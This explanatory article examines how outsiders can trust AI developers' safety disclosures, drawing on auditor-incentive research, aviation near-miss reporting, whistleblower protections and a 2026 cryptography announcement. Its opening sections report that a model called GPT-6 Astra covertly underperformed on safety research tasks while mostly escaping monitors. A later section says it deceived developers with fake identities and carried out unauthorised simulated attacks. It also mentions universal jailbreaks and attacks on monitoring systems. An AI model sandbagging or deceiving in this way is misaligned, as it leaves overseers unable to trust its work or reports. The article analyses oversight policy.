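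The report is believable mainly because it is unflattering to OpenAI. The company told customers that its product sometimes invents excuses, and told regulators that its monitors had not flagged the behaviour in most of these sessions. Outsiders can also check part of the report, since anyone with access to the model can write similar pairs of tasks. Keltan, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had already complained in September that Astra put subtle mistakes into work for the institute. TheZvi quotes the complaint in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* as support for OpenAI's finding, but it is weak support because Keltan admits to disliking OpenAI and ran no controlled comparison.

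OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of OpenAI employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capability requests. Nobody outside the company can check these figures. One honest admission also doesn't prove that OpenAI has published its worst findings. The company took 11 weeks to publish this one, and by then customers had been using the model for more than a month.

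The report also gives readers a new reason to doubt other safety disclosures. Developers increasingly use their own models to help run safety tests. If a model quietly does poor work when testing another model, the developer could publish a reassuring result that it believes but that is wrong.

### Who pays the auditor?

OpenAI seems to accept that its word is not enough. In September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, it wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". Most people lack the access and skill to examine a frontier model, so they have to rely on someone else, who may have reasons to favor the company.

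The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

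- The auditor's assignment was random, so the plant had no say in it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not their characters.

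The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes at once, they couldn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements.

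From 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The developer will publish a redacted summary, and the full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review. A law that requires a company to get an audit usually lets the company choose and pay the auditor. If Illinois does the same, its auditors will face much the same incentives as the old auditors in Gujarat. The incentives might even be worse, because there are only half a dozen large developers, and an auditor that offends one loses a big share of its possible clients. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could have the same problem.

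Illinois could collect the fees itself, assign auditors at random from a list of qualified auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. Repeating an AI test is less conclusive than measuring smoke again, because a model may withstand both teams' tests and still be dangerous. The audit also checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so even an honest auditor could pass a company that promised very little.

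A more ambitious proposal would hand much of the regulator's job to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest that governments set target outcomes, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to invent better ways of checking. This might suit a developer that thinks officials are incompetent, since it would deal with specialists who might understand its models better than a state agency would.

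But developers would choose and pay their own regulators, and many would prefer a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and most still reported what their clients wanted. The government would have to check a sample of the private regulators' work and withdraw licences from bad ones, which requires some of the expertise that the proposal is supposed to let it do without. The proposal also comes partly from the industry, because Jack Clark works at Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI as one of her affiliations.

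Congress could settle the question of payment nationally. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and set a uniform national standard.

### Reporting to someone other than the regulator

An honest company may still hesitate to send bad news to an official who can punish it. American aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

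The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. But the FAA could also suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots were reluctant to report their own errors. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA promises not to use the reports against pilots, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who told NASA about it within ten days avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

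The system has received more than two million reports and now gets about 100,000 a year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody ran a trial, so we can't know how many of these pilots would have reported to the FAA. The reports also don't show how common errors are, because pilots decide what to send. But they do show that people in a regulated industry will admit mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient.

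Illinois has chosen almost the opposite arrangement for AI. From 2028, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the emergency agency and the attorney general, who can seek fines. That makes sense after a disaster, but it would be a poor way to collect near misses, which California's reporting threshold mostly leaves out. A separate body with no power to punish could collect them without weakening the duty to report serious incidents.

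Such a body would find its job harder than NASA does. A pilot can easily stay anonymous among the hundreds of thousands in the United States, but almost any detail about a frontier model would identify its maker. A pilot can also file a report alone after a flight, while a company's report needs its lawyers' approval. The safe harbour would probably also give developers less reason to report. A pilot who drifts off course knows that air traffic controllers may have noticed, whereas a developer with a worrying result from a private test has little to fear from staying silent. A promise from one federal agency wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, unless Congress made it binding on them.

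The federal centre that tests AI models has the technical skill to handle safety reports from developers, as NASA handles those from pilots. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that officials used against Anthropic in June, so developers might distrust it much as pilots distrusted the FAA.

### Employees and government testers

The risk that employees will speak up also makes a company's disclosures more believable. Suppose a developer hides a dangerous test result that 20 employees know about, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is

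1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Whistleblower protection can therefore deter false disclosures even if nobody uses it, but it has to cover enough people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections to employees who work on severe risks. If only four of the 20 qualify and the rest stay silent out of fear, the chance falls to 19%. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a frightening test result may not be evidence of illegal conduct.

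Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. One resignation can encourage others to speak, and shares that will soon be worth a lot of money can keep a whole team quiet. Illinois also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Using it could get problems fixed faster than complaining to the state, but the channel makes the company's public statements more believable only if employees can report outside the company when managers ignore them.

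Government testers see less than employees do, but the developer doesn't pay their salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests supported Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, has also published bad news about companies that cooperate with it. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes how the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Because the institute publishes such findings, it is more believable when it reports that a model did well.

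The tester's independence is limited because it relies on companies for access to unreleased models, and they could reduce that access after an unwelcome report. The model also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so even a tester with no conflict of interest can misjudge how the model would behave elsewhere.

Developers also benefit from these tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found flaws including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Private testers can help too. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent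 three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a general account of how they use models internally and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a developer could tell the public roughly how long its agents work without supervision and show a tester which systems those agents can reach. Readers would have to trust the tester instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the tester is free to contradict the developer in public.

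### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Without other evidence, outsiders would have had little reason to believe the announcement, because both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful.

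But governments had the evidence first. The companies had reported the weaknesses to American officials, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

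The British agency doesn't sell AI models, but the discovery did suit its long-standing advice that organisations move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Yet it kept its 2031 target for the most important services, and Whitehouse said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. An agency that wanted to exaggerate the danger would probably have brought the date forward.

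Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, also said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. His statement is slightly weaker evidence because Cloudflare sells protection against such threats.

The companies' own plans also support their claim. They moved up their switch to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027. They would have had to switch eventually, but hurrying takes engineers away from other work. Outsiders will also be able to check some of the results by looking at which encryption the companies' websites offer.

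The public still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA called them part of "a significant threat", while a joint statement from three American bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security executive who thinks both statements can be right, because spies may be storing encrypted messages now to read them years later.

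Published research is much easier to assess. Anthropic had released four papers on cryptography earlier that week, including a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Outside specialists could read the papers and estimate the danger themselves. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, they concluded that the attack needs well over 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than any realistic computer could perform.

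A company can sometimes prove that a secret attack works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the company's earlier research, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could also keep the code private and ask a sceptic to create a new pair of keys and send it the public one. If the company sent back the matching secret key, the sceptic would know that the attack worked, but not how. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to make sure that it proves the right statement.

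A public demonstration would also have told criminals which algorithm to study, so the companies had a good reason to show their evidence to governments instead. But they consulted American officials closely about what to disclose and when, so their account and the government's were not fully independent. Still, the officials were not simply repeating what the companies wanted. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, and the companies' statement suggests that they have continued it. People who trust neither the companies nor the American government can still turn to the British confirmation, though the public doesn't know whether British experts reproduced the discovery or only reviewed American evidence.
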